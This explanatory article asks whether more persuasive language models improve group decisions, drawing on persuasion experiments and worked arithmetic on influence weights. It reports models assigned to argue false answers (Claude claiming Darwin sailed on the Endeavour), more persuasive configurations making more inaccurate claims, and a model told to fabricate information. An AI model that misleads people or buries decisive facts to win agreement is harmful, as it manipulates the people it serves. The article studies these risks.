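# Whether more persuasive language models improve the decisions of groups of humans and AI agents

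## What it means for persuasion to improve a group's decision

A language model, such as the one behind ChatGPT, is a computer program that has learned from very large amounts of text to write and converse in ordinary language. Córdova, Chiang and colleagues (2026) note in *LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making* that some people now bring a private AI assistant to meetings, and some organisations add a shared one to the team's workspace. A mixed group has at least one person and at least one AI agent taking part in the same decision. It is an open question whether a more persuasive model makes such a group decide better or cooperate more.

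Suppose a hiring panel of three people and an AI is choosing between two candidates, Lee and Novak. Before the meeting, two of the people prefer Lee and the third prefers Novak. The AI argues well for Novak, answers each objection, and persuades the other two, so all three people vote for Novak. This doesn't show that the panel made a better decision. That depends on whether Novak would do the job better than Lee, whether the panel gave the AI's opinion too much weight, and whether a panelist who knew of a bad reference for Novak kept quiet once the others supported Novak.

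### Ability, tendency and influence

Persuasive ability is how far a speaker can move other people's beliefs or choices toward a chosen position. To measure the change the speaker causes, researchers ask people for their views, let some of them hear the speaker, then ask everyone again and compare how far the two groups moved toward that position. Persuasive tendency is how readily a speaker asserts and advocates, whether or not anyone changes their mind. Compliant tendency is how readily a speaker accommodates others and adopts what they say.

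A researcher can score a model's persuasive and compliant tendencies without observing it interact with anyone. He, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Persuasive and Compliant Tendencies Predict Group Decision-Making in Humans and Language Models*, gave models a questionnaire before having them play the party game Werewolf, and placed each model on a single scale from compliant to persuasive based on its answers. A score on that scale describes how a model prefers to behave, but doesn't show whether it would persuade anyone.

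Influence is the effect a speaker had on a particular group's decision. *Action-based confidence sharing and collective decision making* measures it by giving a member a 1 if the member's private answer becomes the group's decision, and a 0 otherwise. This is easy to count, but a member who agreed with everybody from the start also gets a 1. When the decision is a number, influence weight is more informative. It is the share of the group's final judgment that comes from one member's initial view. Suppose the three panelists rate Novak at 6 out of 10 on average before the meeting, the AI rates Novak at 10, and the panel settles on 9. The final rating is three quarters of the way from the humans' average to the AI's rating, so the AI's weight is 0.75. If all four members had equal influence, the AI's weight would be 0.25 and the panel would settle on 7.

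A model can score high on one of these and low on another. A model that could persuade the whole panel may spend the meeting summarising and asking questions because its developers trained it to. Another may argue for its candidate in every message and persuade no one. Influence also comes from sources other than skill. The psychologist Norman Maier (1967) reported in *Assets and Liabilities in Group Problem Solving* that appointing someone leader made that person dominate the discussion, regardless of how well they solved problems. Becker, Almaatouq and Horvát (2020) point out in *Network Structures of Collective Intelligence* that a stubborn member can also gain influence, because the others revise their views and that member does not.

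### What counts as success

The group outcome is the result for the whole group, not one member's success in persuading the others. The right measure depends on the task.

Some questions have a right answer that somebody can check, such as a sum, the number of gumballs in a jar, or a forecast once the date has passed. The measure for these questions is accuracy, either the share of groups that answer correctly or the distance between a group's estimate and the truth.

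In a hidden profile, members can find the right answer only by pooling facts that each holds privately. *Bringing Everyone to the Table* (Alsobay, Rothschild and colleagues, 2025) built one around the choice of a city for a sporting event. Favourable facts scored +1, neutral facts 0 and unfavourable facts −1. On the full set of facts, the fictional cities of Eldoron, Myloria and Cragnio scored 6, 2 and 0. But each of the five members saw only some of the facts, which gave Myloria a score of 3 and Eldoron only 1 or 2. Five honest people who argue well from what they know can therefore all agree on the wrong city. A group succeeds if it chooses the best option after discussion. Researchers often also count the private facts that members shared, which helps explain the result but can't replace it as the measure of success.

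In a social dilemma, each member of a group gains by holding back, but all lose if everyone does. For example, four people each get $10 and can contribute any part of it to a common pot, which the experimenter doubles and splits equally. Each contributed dollar returns only 50 cents to the person who gave it, so each person earns more by keeping it. Yet all four end up with $20 each if they contribute everything, and only $10 each if nobody contributes. Researchers measure contributions, total earnings and, where the rules set a target, whether the group reaches it. A group can do well on one of these measures and badly on another. In a version where the group needs $20 in the pot to avert a loss and gains nothing from a larger sum, a persuader who talks all four into contributing their full $10 gets the group to the target but wastes $20.

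Researchers have no reference answers for questions of value, such as how to divide a budget between a school and a hospital, but they can measure agreement, fairness toward the people who wanted something else, and satisfaction with the outcome and the discussion. These also matter in practice, because people often have to carry out what they decide. Maier distinguished the quality of a decision from its acceptance, and argued that a poorer solution that people accept can work better than a superior one that they don't.

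Agreement is the easiest of these to observe, and groups often confuse it with having found the right answer. Maier and Hoffman studied small leaderless groups and, for each proposal, subtracted the number of critical comments from the number of supportive ones. The first proposal to reach +15 became the group's choice about 85% of the time, whatever its quality, and better ideas raised later had little chance. A vocal minority could push a proposal to that mark. In other experiments, untrained leaders had to get a second solution from their group after it had settled on one, and the second tended to be better. Maier thought this was because the leader had already won the argument and so stopped dominating.

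A unanimous vote for Novak could thus come from shared insight, from one member's persistence, or from conformity, in which people change their stated views because others disagree rather than because of the others' reasons. Conformity is a problem even for questions of value, where agreement is part of the goal. As a partial check, researchers can ask people separately afterwards how much they personally agree with their group's choice, as Alsobay and colleagues did.

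### Where the AI sits

The AI was a member of the hiring panel, and it spoke to everyone and tried to shape the group's decision. It could instead privately advise one panelist, who would then present its arguments as their own. If all three panelists consulted the same model, their seemingly separate opinions might come from a single source.

An AI can also act as an advocate before a judge. In a debate, two advocates argue for opposing answers and the judge decides. In a consultancy, a single advocate argues for an assigned answer, which may be right or wrong, and the judge hears no opposing advocate. Finally, an AI can act as a facilitator, which steers how a group discusses without arguing for an option, for example by drawing out a quiet panelist. A facilitator only needs to persuade people to speak up, not to adopt its view. These roles overlap somewhat. For example, Córdova and colleagues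 tested both a facilitator that wrote to the whole group and one that wrote to each member privately.

### Random assignment and confidence intervals

Alsobay and colleagues randomly assigned 281 groups to four conditions: no facilitator, a single written reminder to share information, a human facilitator, and an AI facilitator. If groups had chosen for themselves, the better organised ones might have been the ones that asked for a facilitator, which would make facilitators look more effective than they are. Random assignment makes clever or talkative groups as likely to land in one condition as in another, so a difference in results too large to be explained by chance is evidence that the treatment caused it.

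Chance always has some effect on an experiment's result, and a 95% confidence interval shows how much uncertainty remains. Córdova and colleagues gave 46 three-person groups a hidden-profile hiring task with no facilitator. In 15 groups (32.6%), all three members voted for the best candidate, which counted as success. Another 46 groups would probably have given a somewhat different figure. The 95% confidence interval runs from 20.9% to 47.0%, so the data fit a true success rate of roughly a fifth and also one of nearly a half. The method that produces such intervals captures the true rate in about 95 of 100 repetitions of an experiment. Researchers also calculate confidence intervals for the difference between two conditions. They usually call the difference statistically significant if the interval excludes zero, because an interval that includes zero means the data are compatible with no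 effect.

### Do good arguments win, or confident people?

Research on human groups supports two opposed expectations about how a persuasive member affects a group's decision. The more hopeful expectation is that good arguments spread correct answers. The psychologist Patrick Laughlin studied "intellective" tasks, which have an answer that someone can demonstrate in words or mathematics. Groups follow the rule "truth wins" on many of these tasks: one member who understands the problem is enough to convince the others. Hugo Mercier and Dan Sperber, who hold that the main function of human reasoning is to argue with other people, offered an explanation in an interview with ProSocial World (2018). They said that people are biased and lazy when they produce reasons for their own side, but much more objective and demanding when they evaluate someone else's. On this view, a fluent speaker with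 a bad argument should fail to persuade the group.

Trouche, Sander and Mercier (2014), in *Arguments, More Than Confidence, Explain the Good Performance of Reasoning Groups*, tested the idea on students at the University of Neuchâtel. The students tried a puzzle alone and then in groups of three to five: Paul is looking at Linda, and Linda is looking at Patrick. Paul is married and Patrick is not. Is a married person looking at an unmarried one? The answer is yes, because if Linda is married, she is looking at Patrick, and if she is not, Paul is looking at her. Most people answer that it is impossible to tell. Alone, 19 of the 87 students in the final analysis (22%) gave the right answer with a valid reason. After discussion, 55 (63%) did. All 11 groups that contained a correct member adopted the correct answer. In five of those groups, a single member had faced a unanimous majority, and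 in four, a wrong member was the most confident or a correct member was not.

The researchers reported the perfect score after excluding another group that had a correct member and still answered otherwise, on the argument that widowers and people in civil unions may be neither married nor unmarried. They also had no comparison group that tried the puzzle twice without talking, but another of their experiments suggests that a second attempt alone doesn't explain the improvement. They showed people in Paris a randomly chosen printed argument about short arithmetic puzzles. Readers who had been wrong switched in 18 of 40 cases after seeing an argument for the right answer, while readers who had been right switched in none of 35 cases after seeing an argument for the wrong one. Claidière, Trouche and Mercier, in *Argumentation and the Diffusion of Counter-Intuitive Beliefs*, likewise found that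 a counterintuitive answer spread through large groups when people could argue, and spread little or not at all when they could only show each other their answers.

A more pessimistic view is that confident or talkative members sway a group whether or not they are right. Maier listed talking more, persuading and wearing down the opposition as ways to take over a discussion, and argued that none of them is related to problem-solving ability. Scientific American's *Confidence Wins over Smarts* describes a study in which students judged the most talkative members of their groups to be the smartest, even when those members had given more wrong answers to math problems than quieter members had.

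Becker and colleagues tested how discussion affects the accuracy of a group's estimates. In 100 online groups of 20, people discussed a question with a numerical answer and were paid according to their accuracy. Everyone wrote down an estimate, chatted for three minutes and then gave a final estimate. How much people talked was almost unrelated to the accuracy of their first estimates (a correlation of 0.05, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one). But groups were significantly more likely to improve when the most talkative member's first estimate was on the same side of the group's average as the truth. Overall, discussion brought the average closer to the truth in 54% of groups, barely better than chance. The figure was 69% where most members' first estimates were on the same side of the average as the truth, and 40% where most were on the other side.

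The experiment randomly assigned participants either to discuss the question or only to exchange numbers, but it did not randomize how much each person talked. A talkative member who leans toward the correct answer is also more likely to be in a group that leans that way, so the rest of the group may account for part of the apparent effect of talking.

These results differ largely because of the tasks. The proof about Linda takes one sentence, but nobody can prove a numerical estimate in three minutes of chat, so people have little to go on except how sure or insistent somebody sounds. *The Persuasive Power of Knowledge* predicts that confidence should matter most where arguments are hard to formulate. Group size may also contribute. *Group Discussion as Interactive Dialogue or as Serial Monologue* (Fay, Garrod and Carletta, 2000) found that in five-person discussions, people are influenced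 most by those they talk with. A dominant speaker has more opportunity to influence the group in a chat among twenty.

Groups do not always adopt a correct answer, even when it can be proved. When Trouche and colleagues gave arithmetic problems to ten-year-olds, only 8 of the 13 groups that had a correct member on one problem chose the correct answer, and correctness predicted the outcome no better than confidence did. They also cite an experiment by Zarnoth and Sniezek (1997) in which pairs solved easy mathematical problems. All 24 pairs whose more confident member was right adopted that member's answer, but so did 7 of the 12 pairs whose more confident member was wrong. The University of Oregon's course notes *Group Problem Solving* give a more cautious rule, "truth-supported wins", which says that a correct answer generally needs the support of two members, and that one is enough only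 for puzzles that people solve in a flash of insight.

Following the most confident member sometimes helps a group. Science News' *Two heads sometimes better than one* describes how the psychologist Asher Koriat built simulated groups from people's separate answers and let the most confident member decide. These groups beat the best individuals when most people knew the answer, but did worse than even the worst performer when most people did not.

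Hiring is closer to estimation than to the puzzle about Linda. A panelist can check a reference, but nobody can prove during the meeting that Novak will do the job better, so the panel has to decide how much to trust each member's judgment. *Dynamical Networks of Influence in Small Group Discussions* (2018) reports that groups perform well when their members' influence reflects their skills, and poorly otherwise. An AI that argues well will probably get a large share of the influence on such a panel, but this will improve the choice only if the AI judges candidates well enough to justify that share.

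## How persuasive language models are, and whether they persuade people toward the truth

It matters for the hiring panel how persuasive current models are, and whether they are more persuasive when they are right. Both questions are easiest to study in a chat between one persuader and one listener, because nobody else is there to change the listener's mind.

### Measuring persuasion one to one

On questions of opinion, researchers usually measure persuasion by how far people's agreement with a statement moves on a scale from 0 to 100. Suppose average agreement with a rent cap rises from 40 to 52 among people who talked to a persuader, and from 40 to 42 in a control group that had no persuasive conversation. The persuader's effect is 10 points, because agreement would have risen by 2 points without the persuader.

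On quiz questions, researchers can measure compliance, the share of answers that match what the persuader argued for. This includes answers from people who would have chosen them anyway. If 70% of people already know the right answer, even an unconvincing persuader who argues for it may get 70% compliance. Compliance is useful for comparing two persuaders on the same questions, but researchers also need a group that answered alone to measure how persuasion changed accuracy.

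A third measure is behaviour, such as how much of a small payment people give to charity after the chat. Unlike a higher rating on a scale, a donation costs them money.

### A quiz with honest and dishonest persuaders

*Large Language Models Are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Human Persuaders* (Schoenegger, Salvi and colleagues, 2025) tested persuasion on questions that have a right answer. The study randomly assigned 1,242 people in the United States to be quiz takers or persuaders. Each quiz had ten questions with two options each. Some were true-or-false trivia, some paired a real answer with an invented one (the capital of Vanuatu is either Port Vila or the nonexistent Port Alba), and some were forecasts, such as whether New York would be warmer in two weeks.

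About a fifth of the quiz takers answered alone. The others spent two to three minutes on each question chatting with either a human persuader or Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. For each question, the persuader was randomly assigned to argue for the right answer or the wrong one. Persuaders saw the correct answer, or the recent trend if the question was a forecast. Quiz takers knew only that their partner might be a person or an AI and might or might not be helpful.

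Everyone received £5. The 50 most persuasive human persuaders and 75 of the most accurate quiz takers each received a £10 bonus.

One question was whether Darwin's ship was called the Beagle, which it was. Claude was assigned to argue that it wasn't, and wrote that Darwin had sailed on the Endeavour and that people get confused because he wrote about beagles. A human persuader with the same task claimed that the ship was called the Terrier, after the builder's favourite breed of dog.

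Claude was more persuasive than the human persuaders. When it argued for the right answer, quiz takers chose that answer 88.6% of the time, compared with 85.1% for human persuaders. When it argued for a wrong answer, they chose it 45.7% of the time, compared with 35.4% for human persuaders. The table shows the percentage of questions that quiz takers answered correctly. The last row comes from a follow-up experiment with partly different questions.

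| Persuader | Answering alone | Persuader argues for the right answer | Persuader argues for the wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 70.2 | 78.0 | 62.4 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 70.2 | 82.4 | 55.1 |
| DeepSeek v3 | 75.3 | 83.6 | 57.8 |

Claude raised accuracy by 12.2 points when it argued for the truth and lowered it by 15.1 points when it argued against it. Human persuaders moved accuracy by 7.8 points each way. Averaged over both directions, people who talked to Claude were 68.8% accurate, slightly below the 70.2% for people who had no help. Claude's greater skill did not help the quiz takers overall because the experiment assigned it at random to argue for or against the truth.

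People who answered alone were right 70% of the time, so accuracy had more room to fall than to rise. The larger loss therefore doesn't show that it is easier to persuade people of falsehoods than of truths. When the researchers left out 12 questions that more than 90% of solo quiz takers got right, the gain in accuracy when Claude argued for right answers grew to 15.3 points, and the loss when it argued for wrong answers shrank to 10.9. Without those questions, Claude's lead over human persuaders in getting people to choose right answers was no longer statistically significant.

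Trouche and colleagues found that nobody who was right about an arithmetic puzzle switched after reading an argument for a wrong answer. The quiz takers were much easier to mislead, probably because a reader can check each step of an argument about arithmetic but can't work out a fact, such as the name of Darwin's ship, by reasoning.

The follow-up experiment recruited 559 more people, who answered questions alone or with the language model DeepSeek v3. Questions about personal finance and conspiracy theories replaced the forecasts. DeepSeek raised accuracy by 8.3 points when it argued for correct answers and lowered it by 17.5 points when it argued for wrong ones. This experiment had no human persuaders, so the researchers compared DeepSeek with the human persuaders from the first experiment, on the types of question used in both experiments. People complied with DeepSeek significantly more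 often than with the human persuaders only when it argued for wrong answers (34.7% against 28.2%).

On the same types of question, people complied with Claude more often than with DeepSeek overall (67.2% against 62.6%), although the gap was not significant for right answers or wrong answers alone. DeepSeek's larger loss of accuracy therefore doesn't show that it is better at misleading people. Excluding the forecasting questions, Claude's loss was about 19 points. The researchers also didn't randomly assign people between the two models, so the comparison is tentative.

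### Why the models' advantage faded

Both models' advantage over human persuaders shrank over the ten questions. On the first question, compliance with Claude was about 13 points higher than with humans, and it fell by about one point with each further question. Compliance with DeepSeek started about 7 points higher and fell by 0.8 points per question, so it was no higher than with humans by the end. Compliance with human persuaders stayed level.

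The decline was significant only for questions on which the models argued for the wrong answer. Schoenegger and colleagues looked at cases where a quiz taker stayed at least 80% confident in the right answer while Claude argued against it. Quiz takers complied with Claude 72.6% of the time before such an experience and 60.5% after it. With human persuaders, compliance barely changed. The researchers concluded that people learned to discount a model they had caught being wrong. The comparison with human persuaders supports this, because if well-informed quiz takers were simply more likely both to catch a false claim and to resist later ones, compliance with humans should have dropped too.

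The reason people forgave the humans is less clear. Most quiz takers (91%) recognised that Claude was an AI, but that may not be the reason, because about half of those with a human partner wrongly thought their partner was an AI, and they complied about as much as the rest. The models' style may have contributed, since their messages repeated the same turns of phrase more than people's did.

A group that works with the same AI for months might likewise learn when to ignore it. But quiz takers didn't learn the correct answers until the end, so they had to rely on what they already knew to catch false claims. A panelist who knows nothing about Novak's last job couldn't catch a false claim about it that way.

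Claude's wording may explain part of its advantage. Claude used more "maximizers" than human persuaders did. These are words that express full conviction, such as "absolutely", "completely" and "totally". Quiz takers complied more with persuaders who used more of them. In a statistical model, these words accounted for about 1.4 points of Claude's roughly 8-point lead in compliance. Claude also wrote about 70 words per question, compared with 14 for humans. This could explain more of the lead, but the estimate was too uncertain to tell.

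This fits the worry that people follow whoever sounds sure. But the researchers didn't vary the wording experimentally, so something else that accompanied the maximizers may have persuaded people. DeepSeek used maximizers even more than Claude did but was less persuasive.

### What makes a model persuasive

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports a much larger set of experiments on what makes some models more persuasive than others. Nearly 77,000 UK adults held about 91,000 conversations with 19 models. In each conversation, the model tried to move the participant toward an assigned stance on one of 707 political issues, and the researchers measured the change in agreement relative to a control group.

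Larger models were modestly more persuasive, with a tenfold increase in training compute associated with a gain of about 1.6 points. Post-training, the further training a model gets after learning from large amounts of text, could matter more. Two versions of OpenAI's GPT-4o that were thought to be the same size differed by 3.5 points. The researchers also built a second model to predict how persuasive a reply would be, and used it to pick the best of at least 12 candidate replies at each turn. This raised the effect of a small, freely available model from about 6 points to 9, matching the older version of GPT-4o.

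Tailoring arguments to the individual, using details such as their age, politics and initial reasons for their view, added less than half a point to the persuasive effect on average. Instructing models to supply facts and evidence produced a shift of 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 when they were told only to be as persuasive as possible. Instructions to appeal to the listener's moral values, or to use the sympathetic listening of "deep canvassing", were less effective than the instruction only to be persuasive.

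Across the models' different strategies, conversations with more checkable claims were more persuasive. Each extra claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion, and differences in the number of claims accounted for 44% of the variation in persuasiveness across all conditions.

### More claims, fewer of them accurate

Hackenburg and colleagues then used a model with web search to check 466,769 of these claims. Professional fact-checkers rated some of the same claims and largely agreed with the model. The model rated 81% of the claims as mostly accurate, but several changes that made models more persuasive also lowered that share. The newer version of GPT-4o was 3.5 points more persuasive than the older one, and its share of accurate claims was 12.5 percentage points lower. When the newer version was told to concentrate on information, only 62% of its claims were accurate, compared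 with 78% under other instructions.

They also estimated that choosing the model, instructions and training for maximum persuasion would shift agreement by 15.9 points, compared with 9.4 in the average condition. A model set up this way would make 22.1 checkable claims per conversation, 29.7% of them inaccurate, compared with 5.6 claims, 16% of them inaccurate, in the average condition. A listener would therefore hear six or seven inaccurate claims instead of about one, but also about 15 accurate claims instead of about five.

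The number of claims a model made seems more likely to have persuaded people than the inaccuracy of some of them. When the researchers told one model to use fabricated information, it made more inaccurate claims but was no more persuasive. Across all conditions, inaccurate claims had no additional effect once the researchers accounted for the total number of claims. A model that makes more claims probably also gets more of them wrong.

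More persuasive models are sometimes also more accurate. Among models with identical post-training, larger ones were both more persuasive and more accurate. A developer could in principle build a model that is both, but a listener can infer little about a model's accuracy from how persuasive it is.

Even accurate claims can support a bad conclusion. The AI on the hiring panel could list 15 true facts in Novak's favour and leave out the one that should decide the matter. The UK experiments can't show how often this happens, because political issues have no established correct answers to check people's conclusions against.

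### Against debaters and fundraisers

The models in these experiments date from 2025 or earlier. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, a preprint that first appeared in June 2026) tested several newer models against skilled people. Each listener discussed one of ten British policy proposals with a persuader, without knowing whether the persuader was a person or an AI. The control group chatted with an AI about something unrelated to politics.

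Ordinary people shifted listeners' agreement by 4.7 points, and the best performers from a persuasion tournament with 1,154 entrants shifted it by 7.2. The strongest human persuaders were 56 debaters who had all reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition. They chose the issues themselves, had about eight hours of paid preparation and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. They shifted agreement by 8.3 points, and the AI models shifted it by 4.6 points more than they did. Of the listeners who had initially opposed the proposal, 48% supported it after talking to an AI, compared with 24–34% after talking to a human, depending on the group of persuaders.

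The researchers then gave 43 of the debaters two four-hour coaching sessions. The debaters could practise against the AI, see how well each of their conversations had gone and read what the AI would have written in their place. Afterwards, the debaters used more facts, but their one-point improvement was not statistically significant.

Debaters took a minute and a half to write a message of about 54 words, while the AI wrote 294 words in under a second. When the researchers held the AI to human length and speed, the gap closed, and the AI was exactly as persuasive as the coached debaters. Its checkable claims fell from about 37 per conversation to 12. Across 13 human and AI conditions, the number of claims predicted persuasiveness closely, and better than the number of accurate claims did.

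The restriction changed both length and speed, so we can't tell which mattered. The setup may also have held the humans back, because they could not paste in prepared text or type while waiting for a reply. Still, the result is consistent with the 2025 experiments on the importance of volume. It is not consistent with the quiz result on conviction, because the AI here used fewer maximizers than people did and still won. Perhaps conviction matters more in a two-minute exchange about a single fact, where there is little room for evidence.

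Listeners were poor judges of accuracy. Whether they thought their partner had lied or made things up was almost unrelated to the share of the partner's claims that were inaccurate (a correlation of 0.05). The more hopeful expectation about groups depends on people being demanding when they evaluate other people's arguments. These listeners apparently couldn't be, at least while reading 300 words at a time on subjects they couldn't look up as they went.

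Hackenburg and colleagues also measured behaviour. They compared Claude Opus 4.6 with 18 canvassers from a British firm that had raised more than £800,000 for the charity Save the Children. After a chat, participants could give the charity any part of a £1 bonus. Compared with the control group, the canvassers raised donations by 6.6 pence per person and the AI by 21.3 pence. Donors gave up real money, but very little, and people may be harder to persuade when more is at stake.

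Five to ten months later, the AI's effect on attitudes had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the researchers could no longer detect any effect from human persuaders. When participants made a new donation decision after about four and a half months, neither the AI nor the human persuaders had a detectable effect. This decline matters little for a panel that votes at the end of its meeting, but more for a group that has to stand by its decision for a year.

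### Persuading people without asking them anything

In *Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind*, Moore, Cooper and colleagues (2026) tested whether o3, a reasoning model that OpenAI released in 2025, begins persuading someone by finding out what they know and want, as a good human advocate might. Theory of mind is the ability to understand people's behaviour in terms of what they believe and want, and planning theory of mind is the ability to use that understanding to decide what to say.

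In the game, a persuader tries to get a target to choose one of three proposals. Suppose the proposals concern AI policy, and the target likes safety, fast development and public trust. The persuader wants proposal A, but the target initially prefers C because it lacks some of the facts. It will switch to A if it learns that A speeds up development and that C reduces safety, but if it also learns everything good about B, it will choose B. The persuader knows all the facts and has to choose which to reveal and which to withhold. In one condition it can see what the target knows and values, and in the other it has to ask.

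The first target was a bot that answered questions truthfully, volunteered nothing and changed its choice only when the facts justified it. When o3 could see the bot's knowledge and values, it succeeded in 65% of games, against 22% for human persuaders. When o3 had to ask the bot about them, it succeeded in 6%, no better than chance, while humans succeeded in 29%. In these games, humans asked more questions than o3 (6.1 against 4.7) and revealed about half as many facts (2.5 against 5.3).

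The second experiment replaced the bot with people role-playing assigned values. When the target's knowledge and values were hidden, o3 succeeded in 51% of games and human persuaders in 34%. o3 asked about the target's knowledge or values in fewer than half of these games, and revealed more than four facts per game on average. In a third experiment, where people acted on their own values, o3 succeeded in 43% of games and human persuaders in 37%. These results show that o3 could persuade people far more often than chance while asking them almost nothing. They don't establish that it was better than human persuaders, because neither difference was statistically significant and each condition had only 23 to 57 games.

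Moore and colleagues think that people made this easier by volunteering what they knew and wanted. People may also have responded to rhetoric or to the amount of information. The poor result against the bot could also come from trouble with planning several steps ahead or with such an uncooperative partner. People who played the assigned roles chose as well as the bot would have on the same information, and sometimes better, because some games had an option that suited both sides.

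In a group where members know different things, this way of persuading could do more harm. The five people choosing between Eldoron and Myloria each had facts that favoured Myloria, the worse city, and an AI in place of one of them would too. It would need to ask questions to find out which city to argue for, whereas the persuader in the game already knew everything about the proposals and needed questions only to choose its arguments. If the AI presented its facts at length and convinced the others at once, the group would choose Myloria before anyone mentioned what made Eldoron better.

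This is an inference from conversations between two people, with a single model whose task was to win. A model told to find the best city might ask more questions, and people in a group might volunteer their facts as the human targets did. But a model's success at persuading people is not evidence that it has learned what they know.

### Nobody else in the conversation

One-to-one experiments can't show whether a group would correct a model's false claim or accept it. When Claude wrote that Darwin sailed on the Endeavour, nobody else was there to object. In a group of four, one person who remembered the Beagle might have convinced the others that Claude was wrong, or might have given in because the others believed Claude.

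It is also unclear how a group setting would change the advantage that models get from writing a lot. In the chats, each side wrote in turn, so a listener had time to read a long message and nobody else was waiting to speak. In a group, an AI that posts 300 words within a second could crowd out the slower members, or those members could stop reading its messages.

These experiments are also limited by how they count success. They count a shift in agreement toward the persuader's assigned stance as a success, whatever that stance is, and do the same for an extra penny donated to Save the Children. Only the quiz also measured how the listener fared. But it randomly assigned Claude to argue for a right or wrong answer, so the results don't show which side Claude would have chosen, or whether it would have argued at all. The experiments measure persuasive ability, but a group also depends on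 the model's judgment and its tendency to persuade.

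## When giving one member more influence makes a group more accurate

Simple arithmetic shows how a persuader's judgment and persuasive ability combine to change a group's accuracy. The arithmetic differs for yes-or-no questions, where a person either switches sides or doesn't, and numerical estimates, where a person can move part of the way. The numbers in the worked examples are invented, except those taken from the quiz with Claude and DeepSeek.

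### A yes-or-no question

Suppose a group must choose between two answers, and a share p of its members start with the right one. A persuader then argues for the right answer with probability q, whatever the members think, and for the wrong one otherwise. It has probability s of converting each member who disagrees with it, so s measures its persuasive ability.

If the persuader is right, a share 1 − p of the members disagree with it. It converts a share s of them, so accuracy rises by s(1 − p). If the persuader is wrong, the people who disagree with it are the share p who were right, and accuracy falls by sp. Weighting each case by its probability gives the expected change:

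q × s(1 − p) − (1 − q) × sp = sq − sqp − sp + sqp = s(q − p)

Suppose 60% of members start out right and the persuader converts half of those who disagree. Accuracy rises from 60% to 80% when the persuader is right and falls from 60% to 30% when it is wrong. If the persuader is right 80% of the time, the expected change is 0.8 × 20 − 0.2 × 30, a gain of 10 percentage points. If it is right only half the time, the expected change is 0.5 × 20 − 0.5 × 30, a loss of 5 points.

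A persuader that converted everyone would double both figures, to a gain of 20 points and a loss of 10. Persuasive ability makes the effect larger, but the group benefits only if the persuader is right more often than the people it persuades.

The formula also holds if the persuader and the members tend to be right about the same questions. Cases where both are right add equally to p and q, so q − p depends only on the cases where they disagree. Suppose a company looks back at 100 hiring decisions and finds that an AI and a typical panelist disagreed about 30 of them. If the AI was right in 18 and the panelist in 12, then q − p is 6 points, and an AI that persuades half of the panelists who disagree with it would raise accuracy by 3 points. However, a company seldom learns how the candidates it rejected would have done.

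The formula describes the average member's accuracy, which can rise while the accuracy of the group's majority vote falls. If 101 people are each right 60% of the time, independently of each other, their majority is right about 98% of the time, because more than half of them are rarely wrong at once. After they hear a persuader who is right 80% of the time and converts half of those who disagree, the average member is right 70% of the time. But the majority now almost always follows the persuader, so it is right only about 80% of the time. In a panel of three, the majority starts out right only 65% of the time, and the same persuader raises that to 76%.

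### When true claims are easier to defend

A persuader may convert more people when it is right than when it is wrong. Let s<sub>T</sub> be the share it converts with a true claim and s<sub>F</sub> the share it converts with a false one. The expected change in accuracy is then q × s<sub>T</sub>(1 − p) − (1 − q) × s<sub>F</sub>p. This is positive if

s<sub>T</sub> / s<sub>F</sub> > p(1 − q) / q(1 − p)

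If 60% of a group's members start out right, a persuader who is right half the time improves the group's accuracy only if its true claims convert those who disagree at more than 1.5 times the rate its false claims do. Conversion rates of 60% for true claims and 40% for false ones would leave accuracy unchanged on average. A persuader who is right 30% of the time would need a ratio above 3.5.

A quiz by Schoenegger and colleagues gives a rough estimate of how much more persuasive Claude is when it is right. When Claude argued for the right answer, it corrected about 41% of the errors that people made alone (12.2 of 29.8 percentage points). When it argued for the wrong answer, it turned about 22% of their right answers into wrong ones (15.1 of 70.2 points). The first rate is 1.9 times the second. Because people alone were right 70.2% of the time and Claude argued for the right answer only half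 the time, the ratio had to be 2.4 for the corrections to offset the new errors.

If these rates stayed the same, Claude would have helped people as long as it argued for the right answer more than about 55% of the time, even though people alone were right 70% of the time. DeepSeek would have needed about 68%, compared with 75% for people alone. So a persuader with worse judgment than the people it persuades can still help them if true claims are more persuasive than false ones, though DeepSeek's judgment could be only a little worse. The rates may not apply to an AI that is mistaken rather than assigned to the wrong side, because such an AI probably makes most of its mistakes on hard questions, where fewer people know enough to resist it. There is also evidence that wrong views can spread more easily than right ones. When they do, a persuader has to be right more often than the group's members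 to help.

### A numerical estimate

On numerical questions, a group can combine its members' estimates instead of choosing one, so errors in opposite directions partly cancel. Suppose four people and an AI estimate a product's sales next year. Their errors are independent, and nobody's estimates are too high or too low on average. Each person's standard error is 10 and the AI's is 5, so the AI typically misses by half as much.

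Let w be the AI's influence weight, with the four people sharing the rest equally. The variance of an estimate is the square of its standard error. To find the variance of a weighted average of independent estimates, multiply each estimate's variance by the square of its weight and add up the results. Each person has a variance of 100, so the average of the four has a variance of 100/4 = 25. The AI's variance is also 25. The variance of the group's estimate is therefore

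25w² + 25(1 − w)²

With equal weights for all five members, w is 0.2 and the variance is 17. The variance is lowest, at 12.5, when w is 0.5, because the AI alone is exactly as accurate as the average of the four people. It rises back to 17 when w is 0.8 and to 20.5 when w is 0.9. A more persuasive AI would thus improve this group's estimate until w reaches 0.5, after which each further increase would make the estimate worse.

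The best weights are inversely proportional to the members' variances. At w = 0.5, the AI has four times the weight of each person (0.5 against 0.125) because its variance is a quarter of each person's. In the hiring example, the AI had a weight of 0.75 on a panel with three people. For independent, unbiased ratings, that would be the best weight only if the AI's standard error were a third of each panelist's.

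The AI may also be biased, for example because its training data came mostly from years of fast growth. Suppose its estimates are too high by an amount b on average. The bias is common to all its estimates, so asking it again doesn't remove it, and neither does adding more AI members that make the same error. To count the bias as well as the random error, we can use the mean squared error, which is the variance plus the square of the bias. The AI passes on a share w of its bias to the group, so the group's mean squared error is

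25w² + 25(1 − w)² + b²w²

The group's mean squared error is lowest when w = 25 / (50 + b²). The best weight falls from 0.5 with no bias to 0.33 with a bias of 5, and to 0.17, less than an equal share, with a bias of 10. The table shows the error for different weights.

| AI's influence weight | No bias | Bias of 5 | Bias of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (people only) | 25 | 25 | 25 |
| 0.2 (equal weights) | 17 | 18 | 21 |
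| 0.5 | 12.5 | 18.75 | 37.5 |
| 0.8 | 17 | 33 | 81 |
| 0.9 | 20.5 | 40.75 | 101.5 |

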